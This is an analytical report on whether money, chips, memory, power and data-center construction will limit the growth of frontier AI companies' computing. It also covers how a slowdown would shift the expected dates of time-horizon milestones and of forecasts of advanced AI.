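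World saving sets a broader limit. People, companies and governments save roughly a quarter of world output, or about $30 trillion a year, and most of it already pays for things such as houses, roads and replacements for worn-out machines. The four largest hyperscalers will invest about $730 billion in 2026, equal to 2.4 percent of that. Epoch AI found that hyperscaler spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, a growth factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate it would equal a tenth of world saving in

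T = ln(3,000/730) / ln(1.6) ≈ 3 years.

At the 2026 growth factor of about 1.8, reaching a tenth would take 2.4 years. A tenth is an arbitrary threshold, but reaching it would mean diverting a lot of money to AI from other uses. Interest rates would probably rise, which would make each new data center harder to pay for.

Saving would grow faster if AI made the world richer. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) estimated that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow 3 percent a year to sustain the trend in AI costs until 2030, much faster than it has grown in most of them in recent decades. The estimate is also based on older, lower cost figures. Martens expected that AI hardware worldwide might cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, but hyperscalers' total investment, which includes buildings and some equipment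 unrelated to AI, may pass $1 trillion in 2027.

### Railways and telecoms

Investors have paid for larger booms than this one, relative to the size of the economy. The $730 billion is about 2.3 percent of US output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year, though the companies spend part of it abroad. British railway companies invested about 7 percent of national output at their peak in 1847, while US telecom companies invested a little over 1 percent at their peak in 2000.

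As a share of output, AI investment has already passed the telecom boom but is still far below the railway boom. If hyperscaler spending keeps growing 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year, it will reach 7 percent of US output in two to three years. Investors have put that much of an economy's output into one technology before, during the railway boom, but they kept it up only briefly.

AI companies also have to earn their money back faster than railway and fiber-optic companies did. Railway lines and fiber-optic cables can last for decades, so their owners could recover the cost slowly, and when an owner went bankrupt, the next one could still use them. Anthropic's lease on its TPUs lasts five years. If the chips are worth little after that, the revenue from them has to cover about a fifth of their price every year before anyone makes a profit.

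The telecom boom shows the risk of loans from suppliers. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent young telecom companies money to buy more equipment. When many of those companies failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and the customers, and US telecom investment roughly halved within three years. Broadcom is in a similar position with Anthropic, though Anthropic has far more revenue and cash than most of those borrowers had.

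In Britain's railway boom, share prices peaked in 1845, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847 because many shareholders had paid only a deposit and had to pay the rest as the work went on, even as their shares lost value. AI companies and their lenders have signed long-term contracts that similarly commit them to future payments. If AI shares crashed in 2027, chips and data centers that already had financing could keep coming online into 2028, and computing growth might not slow until a year or two after the crash.

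## The supply of chips, power and data centers

New chip factories take years to build, so more money can't quickly increase the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing faster than the world's total AI computing has grown by taking a larger share of it. If they keep quadrupling their computing each year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they will use half of it between late 2027 and mid-2028. After that, they could keep quadrupling only by taking chips that other companies already use, so they would probably have to slow down even if investors offered unlimited money.

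### Who uses the world's AI computing

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were working if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The table combines the 16 million figure with estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

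| Company | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI division | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

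OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent, or 24 percent if installation took six months. Epoch AI's own estimate in May was 15 to 20 percent.

Other users had most of the rest. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. Google and Meta also use a lot of computing to choose which ads and posts people see. Smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and makers of video and biology models probably account for much of what remains.

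### When the headroom runs out

OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. A company with a small share can grow faster than the total for a while by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If its computing multiplies by g each year and the world's by w, its share multiplies by g/w, so the time it takes to go from a share s to a share S is

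T = ln(S/s) / ln(g/w).

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined share of 20 percent. With g = 4 and w = 3, that share doubles every ln(2)/ln(4/3), or about 2.4, years, so it reaches 80 percent in 4.8 years.

The world's total computing capacity now seems to be growing more slowly than that. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found that the total had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will soon grow at nearly the same rate. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year covers the period since 2022, including the 2023 surge.

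The table counts years from the end of 2025.

| Starting share | Companies' growth factor | World growth factor | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 40% (all five companies) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The starting share matters much less than the difference between the growth rates. If the world's growth factor is 2.5 instead of 3, the share reaches 80 percent almost two years earlier. Starting from 15 percent instead of 20 delays that date by only seven months to a year.

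OpenAI's own plans may be closer to 3.5-fold growth in computing a year. The company expected its data centers' power capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so OpenAI's computing would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

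Quadrupling would become very difficult well before the companies' share reached 80 percent. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing and OpenAI and Anthropic use 50. A year later the world has 250 and the two companies want 200, which leaves 50 for everyone else, the same as before. The companies would need every new chip made that year. If growth continued at the same rates, the next year they would want 800 units when the world had only 625.

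Frontier AI companies can get some capacity by renting existing data centers from other companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But much of the world's capacity is under long contracts, and Google and Meta earn too much from advertising to give up their chips cheaply. Deals like the one for Colossus 1 also only move computing capacity from one frontier AI company to another, so they don't increase the total available to the five as a group.

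The calculation treats the world's growth as fixed, but chipmakers expand partly because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. As the two companies' share rises, their orders have more influence on the total. Their fast growth could therefore raise the world's growth, if chipmakers can expand quickly enough and someone pays for the expansion.

### Why capital expenditure would have to more than double each year

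If the companies used nearly all the world's computing capacity, they could quadruple their own capacity only if the world total quadrupled too. For a total to quadruple every year, the amount added each year must also quadruple. Starting from 100 units of capacity, the world would need to add 300 units in the first year and 1,200 in the second.

Better chips would provide part of that increase. AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, a year. The gain in computing per dollar was larger in 2025, when newly installed computing grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew 1.7-fold. If gains of that size continued, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

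Epoch AI used $1 trillion as a possible starting point for AI capital expenditure in 2027. At those rates, spending would reach $6 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, or between a fifth and a third of what the world now saves in a year. Epoch AI concluded that such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to dramatically speed up the economy.

By the same arithmetic, for supply to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending has to grow only 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold, about as fast as hyperscalers have raised theirs recently. So if OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer increase their share of the world's computing, their own computing would probably keep growing at roughly the world's rate. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would still add chips every year, and the new chips would be better than the old ones.

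### Which parts are scarce

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. The supply of finished chips can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part.

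The table draws on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and a separate Epoch AI analysis of how much of each part the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used.

| Part | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | When it was the main shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | 2025, probably continuing through 2027 |
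| Advanced logic | About 12% | Increasingly from 2026 |

TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by raising its monthly capacity from about 14,500 wafers (the silicon discs on which it assembles the chips) at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory production has been harder to expand. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chip carries more of it, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024, so they cut investment in factories that would have been opening now. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The company's chief executive thinks the shortage could last until 2030.

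Phones and computers used most of TSMC's advanced logic production in 2025, so Nvidia and Google could get more of it by outbidding Apple and others. That is getting harder. The production lines that make the newest AI chips have been running at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more. Packaging, the older bottleneck, was also still in short supply, which is reportedly why analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

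TSMC could have built more factories sooner, but it would bear much of the loss if demand for AI collapsed. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is very nervous about whether the demand is real. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest. TSMC's managers said in October that demand for AI chips was still far above supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026), but the company did not raise its budget.

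CNAS says power was the most common limit on new AI computing before 2026. The limit differs by company. Microsoft was still most worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI's managers said in early 2026 that chips had become the tighter constraint. In April, an analyst at the research firm Omdia still listed power and grid connections among the limits, alongside memory and chip factories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

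Power could become the main limit again once chip production catches up. At the current rate of improvement in energy efficiency, 2.5 times as much computing needs 1.8 times as much power, and four times as much needs 2.9 times. AI data centers could already draw roughly as much power as New York State does at its peak. A power shortage can also worsen the chip shortage, because companies that expect to lack power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

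### What scarcity did to rental prices

The price of renting an AI chip normally falls as better ones come out. In 2026 it rose, even for old chips. Two measures both show an increase but differ widely on its size.

The price of renting an H100 chip rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in early August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Ornn Data found that the H100's price rose 35 percent between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The two data firms disagree much more about the newer B200, whose price rose by at most about a fifth in Silicon Data's figures and by 120 percent in Ornn's.

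Part of the disagreement may come from what each firm counts. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An estimate of what customers paid based on advertised prices would have been about 29 percent too high.

When the price of computing rises, a company's computing capacity grows more slowly than its spending. If a company quadruples its spending while the price rises 35 percent, it gets 4/1.35, or about three times as much computing. If the price fell 20 percent instead, it would get five times as much. Companies with old fixed-price contracts are protected until those contracts end, so the increase mainly affects new capacity, such as the short-term computing that Anthropic rented in the third quarter.

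A company that can't get enough chips at a reasonable price has to ration them. Early in 2026 OpenAI scaled back its video tool Sora to free up computing power for its main products, and Anthropic tightened usage limits at busy times. Both companies lost some sales as a result, so a chip shortage can also slow the revenue growth that is supposed to pay for more chips.

### Why larger projects might take longer

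Edelman and Ho argued in an Epoch AI newsletter in September 2025 that growth in computing would slow as projects became larger. Investors don't know what a much bigger investment would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They will probably pay for a smaller increase, wait until the resulting products go on sale, and then decide whether to continue. Each wait gets longer because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

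| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

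Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI then had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer waits would delay that until around 2035.

The delay is five years, even though $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases away from $15 billion, because delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. Suppose one round takes a year at the starting scale and multiplies computing by 2.2. At ten times the scale, a round takes two years and still multiplies computing by 2.2, so the yearly growth factor falls to √2.2, or about 1.5. Under these assumptions, the company needs 10.2 years to reach $1 trillion instead of 5.3. The difference of 4.9 years is close to the delay that Edelman and Ho estimated.

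They were unsure of the size of the effect and thought it might be only half as large. In that case, the company would need 7.8 years and reach $1 trillion in 2033. They also noted that a company could keep increasing the computing used for its largest models for another year or two by diverting it from other uses.

### How fast companies have built since then

Computing growth has not slowed yet. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025 and up from the 2.2-fold annual growth that Edelman and Ho started from. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

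Three of the largest sites went up quickly. The table gives their capacity in H100-equivalents. The final column shows what Epoch AI projected in the middle of 2026.

| Site | Epoch AI's first record, with no chips running | Capacity in spring 2026 | Due to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | 560,000 | July 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | June 2025 | 760,000 | October 2026 |
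| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 510,000 | November 2026 |

In each projection, the site reaches a million H100-equivalents about 16 months after its first record. Construction sometimes began before that record, and at Abilene it began around 2024, so the full build time there is more than two years. For comparison, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Edelman and Ho expected projects of that size to take two to three years or more, so these sites have matched or beaten their estimate.

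Their estimate of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data center was also too late. Epoch AI now expects the data center to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The next records may take longer, though. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. No known site was due to pass it until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million H100-equivalents. On the seven-month trend, the record would be almost 4 million by then. Hyperion would narrow the gap by reaching 3.7 million three or four months later than the trend. Such a short delay is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since outsiders may not know about some large sites, but construction is more likely to finish late than early.

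Companies have probably avoided the predicted slowdown so far because they can learn whether a project will be profitable before all of it is finished. They open a large site building by building and can rent out or use the first chips while construction continues. Demand also rose so fast in 2026 that investors had little reason to wait.

Chip factories are harder to speed up than data centers. A new one takes two to four years to build, and customers reserved all the output of TSMC's planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. TSMC is trying to shorten the wait by converting older equipment to make more advanced chips (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, 2026). It also has nearly 20 factories under construction. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and new ones in Taiwan and Japan should follow in 2028 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球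 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026).

These factories will open around the time OpenAI and Anthropic would be using half the world's AI computing, if their use keeps quadrupling every year. The factories could keep the world's supply growing 2.5-fold a year, or perhaps somewhat faster, but not fourfold if memory is still short. Any factory TSMC decides to build in response to demand in 2027 will probably not produce chips until 2029 or later.

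## What slower growth would do to AI progress and to forecasts of its arrival

If computing at frontier AI companies grew half as fast, AI would probably improve about half as fast as it does now. A slowdown starting in 2028 would barely delay AI that forecasters expect that year, but it could delay AI they expect in the early 2030s by several years. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will be able to improve itself by then without many more chips.

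### From compute to longer tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' 50 percent time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Compute also grew at a steady rate in those years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon.

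In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C).

If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. The growth rate of A is proportional to

E^λ / A^β,

where E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. If E stayed constant, A would grow more and more slowly as the easy ideas ran out. For A to grow steadily, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. At today's pace of compute growth, most of that adjustment takes only months.

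Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, E + C. That gives their main equation:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (E + C).

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Compute counts twice because it is used for both larger training runs and developing better algorithms. Since the time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been constant in this model. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so if a quantity quadruples each year, halving its growth rate means it doubles each year instead.

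Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, quadrupling compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would multiply the time horizon by 4^0.89, or about 3.4, each year. This is close to the 3.3 that METR measured.

### When hiring slows too

The main equation leaves out researchers. An appendix adds them, with α as the weight of research staff in improving algorithms and 1 − α as the weight of experiments:

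growth rate of Y = ε × [(1 + (1 − α)λ/β) × growth rate of compute + α(λ/β) × growth rate of staff].

With α at about 0.67, the estimate for OpenAI, this comes to roughly 0.60 times the growth rate of compute plus 0.29 times the growth rate of staff. If compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon's growth would slow by about 45 percent instead of 50. If hiring slowed in the same proportion as compute, the slowdown would again be 50 percent. Whitfill and colleagues find it plausible that the two would slow together, since the same investment pays for both.

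Compute matters more than staff in this version. The baseline assumes that compute quadruples and staff grow 1.6-fold each year. A complete hiring freeze would slow the time horizon's growth by about 14 percent. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's total supply has recently, the time horizon's growth would slow by about 29 percent.

AI agents can count as research staff in this equation. If they raised the growth of research labor from 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year, which is within the range of earlier estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, they would offset most of a fall in compute growth from fourfold to threefold.

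### A test on two families of models

To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes that the developers trained in nearly the same way. If ε is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

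They mostly estimated the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, which gave them 30 data points across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

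The line flattened slightly at the top, however. If this reflects a real decline in the returns to compute, a slowdown would cause longer delays, because each later milestone would need a larger increase in compute. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They call their evidence limited because it comes from only two families, both much weaker than the agents whose progress the model is meant to predict.

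### The forecast and what happened in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than on the old trend.

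The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because AI is further from that goal, so more of the remaining progress would come after growth slows.

So far the spending assumption has held up. OpenAI's computing budget tripled in 2026, and the model predicted no slowdown that early. The commitments OpenAI has signed since then imply that its spending will grow about 1.6-fold a year, which also fits a slowdown later in the decade. If each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.1-fold a year, and its models' time horizon would grow a little over half as fast as it would if compute quadrupled every year. OpenAI will probably sign more contracts, though, so these growth rates may be too low.

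The time horizon has grown much faster than the forecast assumed. METR measured a 50 percent time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled every 4.5 months. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about two hours.

This greatly shortens the predicted delays. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80 percent time horizon was about an hour, and a month means 167 working hours. In the rows with a slowdown, the growth rate halves at the start of 2028.

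| Doubling time until 2028 | Slowdown in 2028 | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | No | June 2027 | November 2028 |
| 4.5 months | Yes | June 2027 | October 2029 |
| 7 months | No | March 2028 | May 2030 |
| 7 months | Yes | May 2028 | October 2032 |

At the faster pace, the slowdown doesn't delay the 50 percent milestone and delays the 80 percent milestone by 11 months, compared with seven years in the original forecast. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, the 80 percent milestone would be delayed by only about two and a half years.

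The starting point is uncertain. METR cautions that its confidence intervals are very wide, and it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. But if Opus 4.6's true time horizons were half as long as estimated, each date in the rows without a slowdown would be only one doubling time (4.5 to 7 months) later.

A more serious problem for the model is that progress sped up without a matching increase in compute growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, finds that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. OpenAI's compute was growing only about fourfold a year. A given rate of compute growth was therefore producing around 1.9 times as much growth in time horizon as the old relationship predicted.

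One possible reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies spent little on it at first, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget. If so, the 4.5-month doubling could end even if money and chips remain plentiful.

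### AI research that speeds itself up

The main objection to the model is that it excludes the possibility that matters most to many forecasters, which is that AI might improve faster and faster without new hardware. Some people call this a software-only singularity. If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms would give a company more and better researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues openly exclude this by assuming that only experiments improve algorithms.

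Their version with research staff can show when it would happen. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of research labor is proportional to A. If compute stays constant, the growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(αλ − β).

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if the exponent is positive, while progress slows as ideas get harder to find if it is negative. The exponent is positive only if λ/β is greater than 1/α, or about 1.5. The estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, which implies that progress without new chips would gradually slow. If research needed no experiments at all, α would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 1, which is so close to 0.95 that a small error in the estimate would change whether progress speeds up or slows.

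Automated research could matter a great deal even below the threshold. If companies kept adding chips, they could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. With the same numbers, full automation would make the time horizon grow about 3.1-fold a year even if compute only doubled each year. The same equation gives 2.6-fold a year if the researchers are human, their number grows 1.6-fold a year and compute quadruples each year. So full automation could more than make up for the slower growth in compute, without runaway acceleration.

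That result depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for scarce experiments. In the equation, they are fairly good substitutes. But if an experiment occupies 10,000 chips for a week, a million AI researchers won't make it finish sooner. They could choose more useful experiments or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* points out that no one has seen research with far more talent than compute, and that progress could then fizzle out or become extremely fast.

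Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects rapid self-improvement, but he said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of compute available. The evidence from inside the companies that AI speeds up research is also modest so far. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

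The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model predicts when AI will automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2026 a researcher adapted the model to estimate how much a reduction in compute would slow takeoff, the period of rapid progress after AI takes over AI research.

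The analysis compares two companies whose compute stops growing at the same point. One keeps all its compute, while the other loses nine tenths of it and spreads the cut equally across experiments, AI researchers and training. The second company progresses more slowly than the first, with a median slowdown of about six times and an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a company's coding, the median slowdown is about five times.

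Progress is ten times slower immediately after the cut, because each day of training adds a tenth as much to the model. But algorithms keep improving, so each day of training gradually achieves more. The pace of progress recovers until it matches the rate at which algorithms improve. That rate is lower than before the cut, because the company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers.

If the cut makes research effort k times smaller, the lasting slowdown N is

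N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β)),

where β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. If ideas don't get harder, N equals k. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches the full factor of ten, because a company with little compute needs better algorithms to reach the same ability and the extra improvements are hard to find. If β is 1 and research effort falls fourfold, for example, N is √40, or about 6.3.

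Financial limits are unlikely to take away nine tenths of the world's AI chips. Under the same example values, a company with half the compute it had planned for would have a takeoff that lasted about 1.7 times as long, or about 20 months instead of one year.

### Why constant spending still means progress

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop if compute growth slows around 2029, because companies could keep training new models with the chips they had and would keep buying more.

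The table shows the world's computing capacity under three spending paths, with starting capacity set to 1. It assumes that capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, and that no chips wear out.

| Years later | Growth continues at 2.5-fold | Spending stays constant | Spending halves, then stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
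| 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 39 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Computing capacity would keep growing if spending stopped rising, because companies bought most of the chips in use recently. When capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of the world's capacity is less than a year old, so another year of the same spending would increase it by more than half. Even if spending suddenly halved, capacity would more than triple in four years.

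Constant spending would still slow AI progress a lot. According to the model's main equation, the time horizon would grow 63 percent as fast as before in the first year and 38 percent as fast in the fourth. An advance that needed 2.5 times as much compute would take 1.7 years instead of one. An advance that needed 39 times as much would take more than ten years instead of four, and even longer once old chips started to wear out.

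### A slowdown or a crash

Investors might gradually become less willing to fund AI companies, or they might panic. A crash would reduce spending much more than a gradual decline, but its effect on research is harder to predict because the chips would still exist. Lenders who took chips from a failed company would want to rent them out quickly, so rental prices would probably fall. If prices halved, a surviving company could rent twice as much computing power for the same money. Google and Meta would be best placed to do this because they have profits from other businesses.

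If customers bought less and a surviving company could not cancel its compute contracts, it might even have more compute for research, but it would have less cash for staff. If a company failed, its research teams would break up, and another company might need months or years to rebuild what they knew. The equations above do not include that loss.

Besides reducing compute, a crash would give forecasters another reason to expect advanced AI later. It would most likely follow disappointing sales, which would suggest that AI was further from replacing skilled workers than investors had thought. A chip shortage would not suggest this, because it can happen while customers want more AI than companies can supply.

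Revenue might also fall less than share prices. You and Bye argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then, because many potential users have yet to adopt it. That revenue could pay for a good deal of research after investors lost interest.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

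Forecasters use "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, for quite different things. Their dates therefore differ partly because their targets do.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (goal) |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |
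| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 (median) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (median, April 2026) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 (median) |
| LEAP expert panel | AI that beats top experts at most non-physical work | 2050 (median) |

Legg's estimate comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis's comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. OpenAI stated its goal in its September report on research acceleration. Kokotajlo gave his date in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

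An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo expected it in mid-2028, two years earlier than Lifland's forecast. In August, AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

Metaculus's median forecast for AGI is November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036. Its forecast for "weakly general" AI is September 2027. The AGI median may have moved, because on September 4, 2026, a reader on AI Futures Project's blog quoted Metaculus's AGI date as February 2033.

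The LEAP panel consists of experts and unusually accurate forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the panel's milestone requires AI to outperform the top 10 percent of experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A chip shortage could therefore delay the milestone by making AI too expensive, even if a capable enough model already existed.

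The cost condition can't explain a two-decade gap between LEAP and Kokotajlo, who also expects AI to match top experts soon after it automates research. They clearly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Lee points out that the annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether it came true.

Recent experience supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The main exception was AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions tended to take six to 18 months to come true. If their longer forecasts are off by the same proportion, OpenAI's automated researcher, forecast to be 18 months away as of September 2026, would arrive between March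 2028 and March 2031.

### The limits beside the forecasts

The next table puts these forecasts beside the dates when staff, money and chips might begin to limit growth. The dates for the limits assume that the companies try to keep growing at about their recent rates.

| Period | Forecasts of advanced AI | Limits that might bind |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus); "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | Experienced researchers are already scarce; from late 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic might use half the world's AI computing |
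| 2028 | Automated AI researcher (OpenAI); automated AI research (Kokotajlo) | Anthropic's computing costs might overtake its revenue by the middle of the year; OpenAI could run short of capital without new funding |
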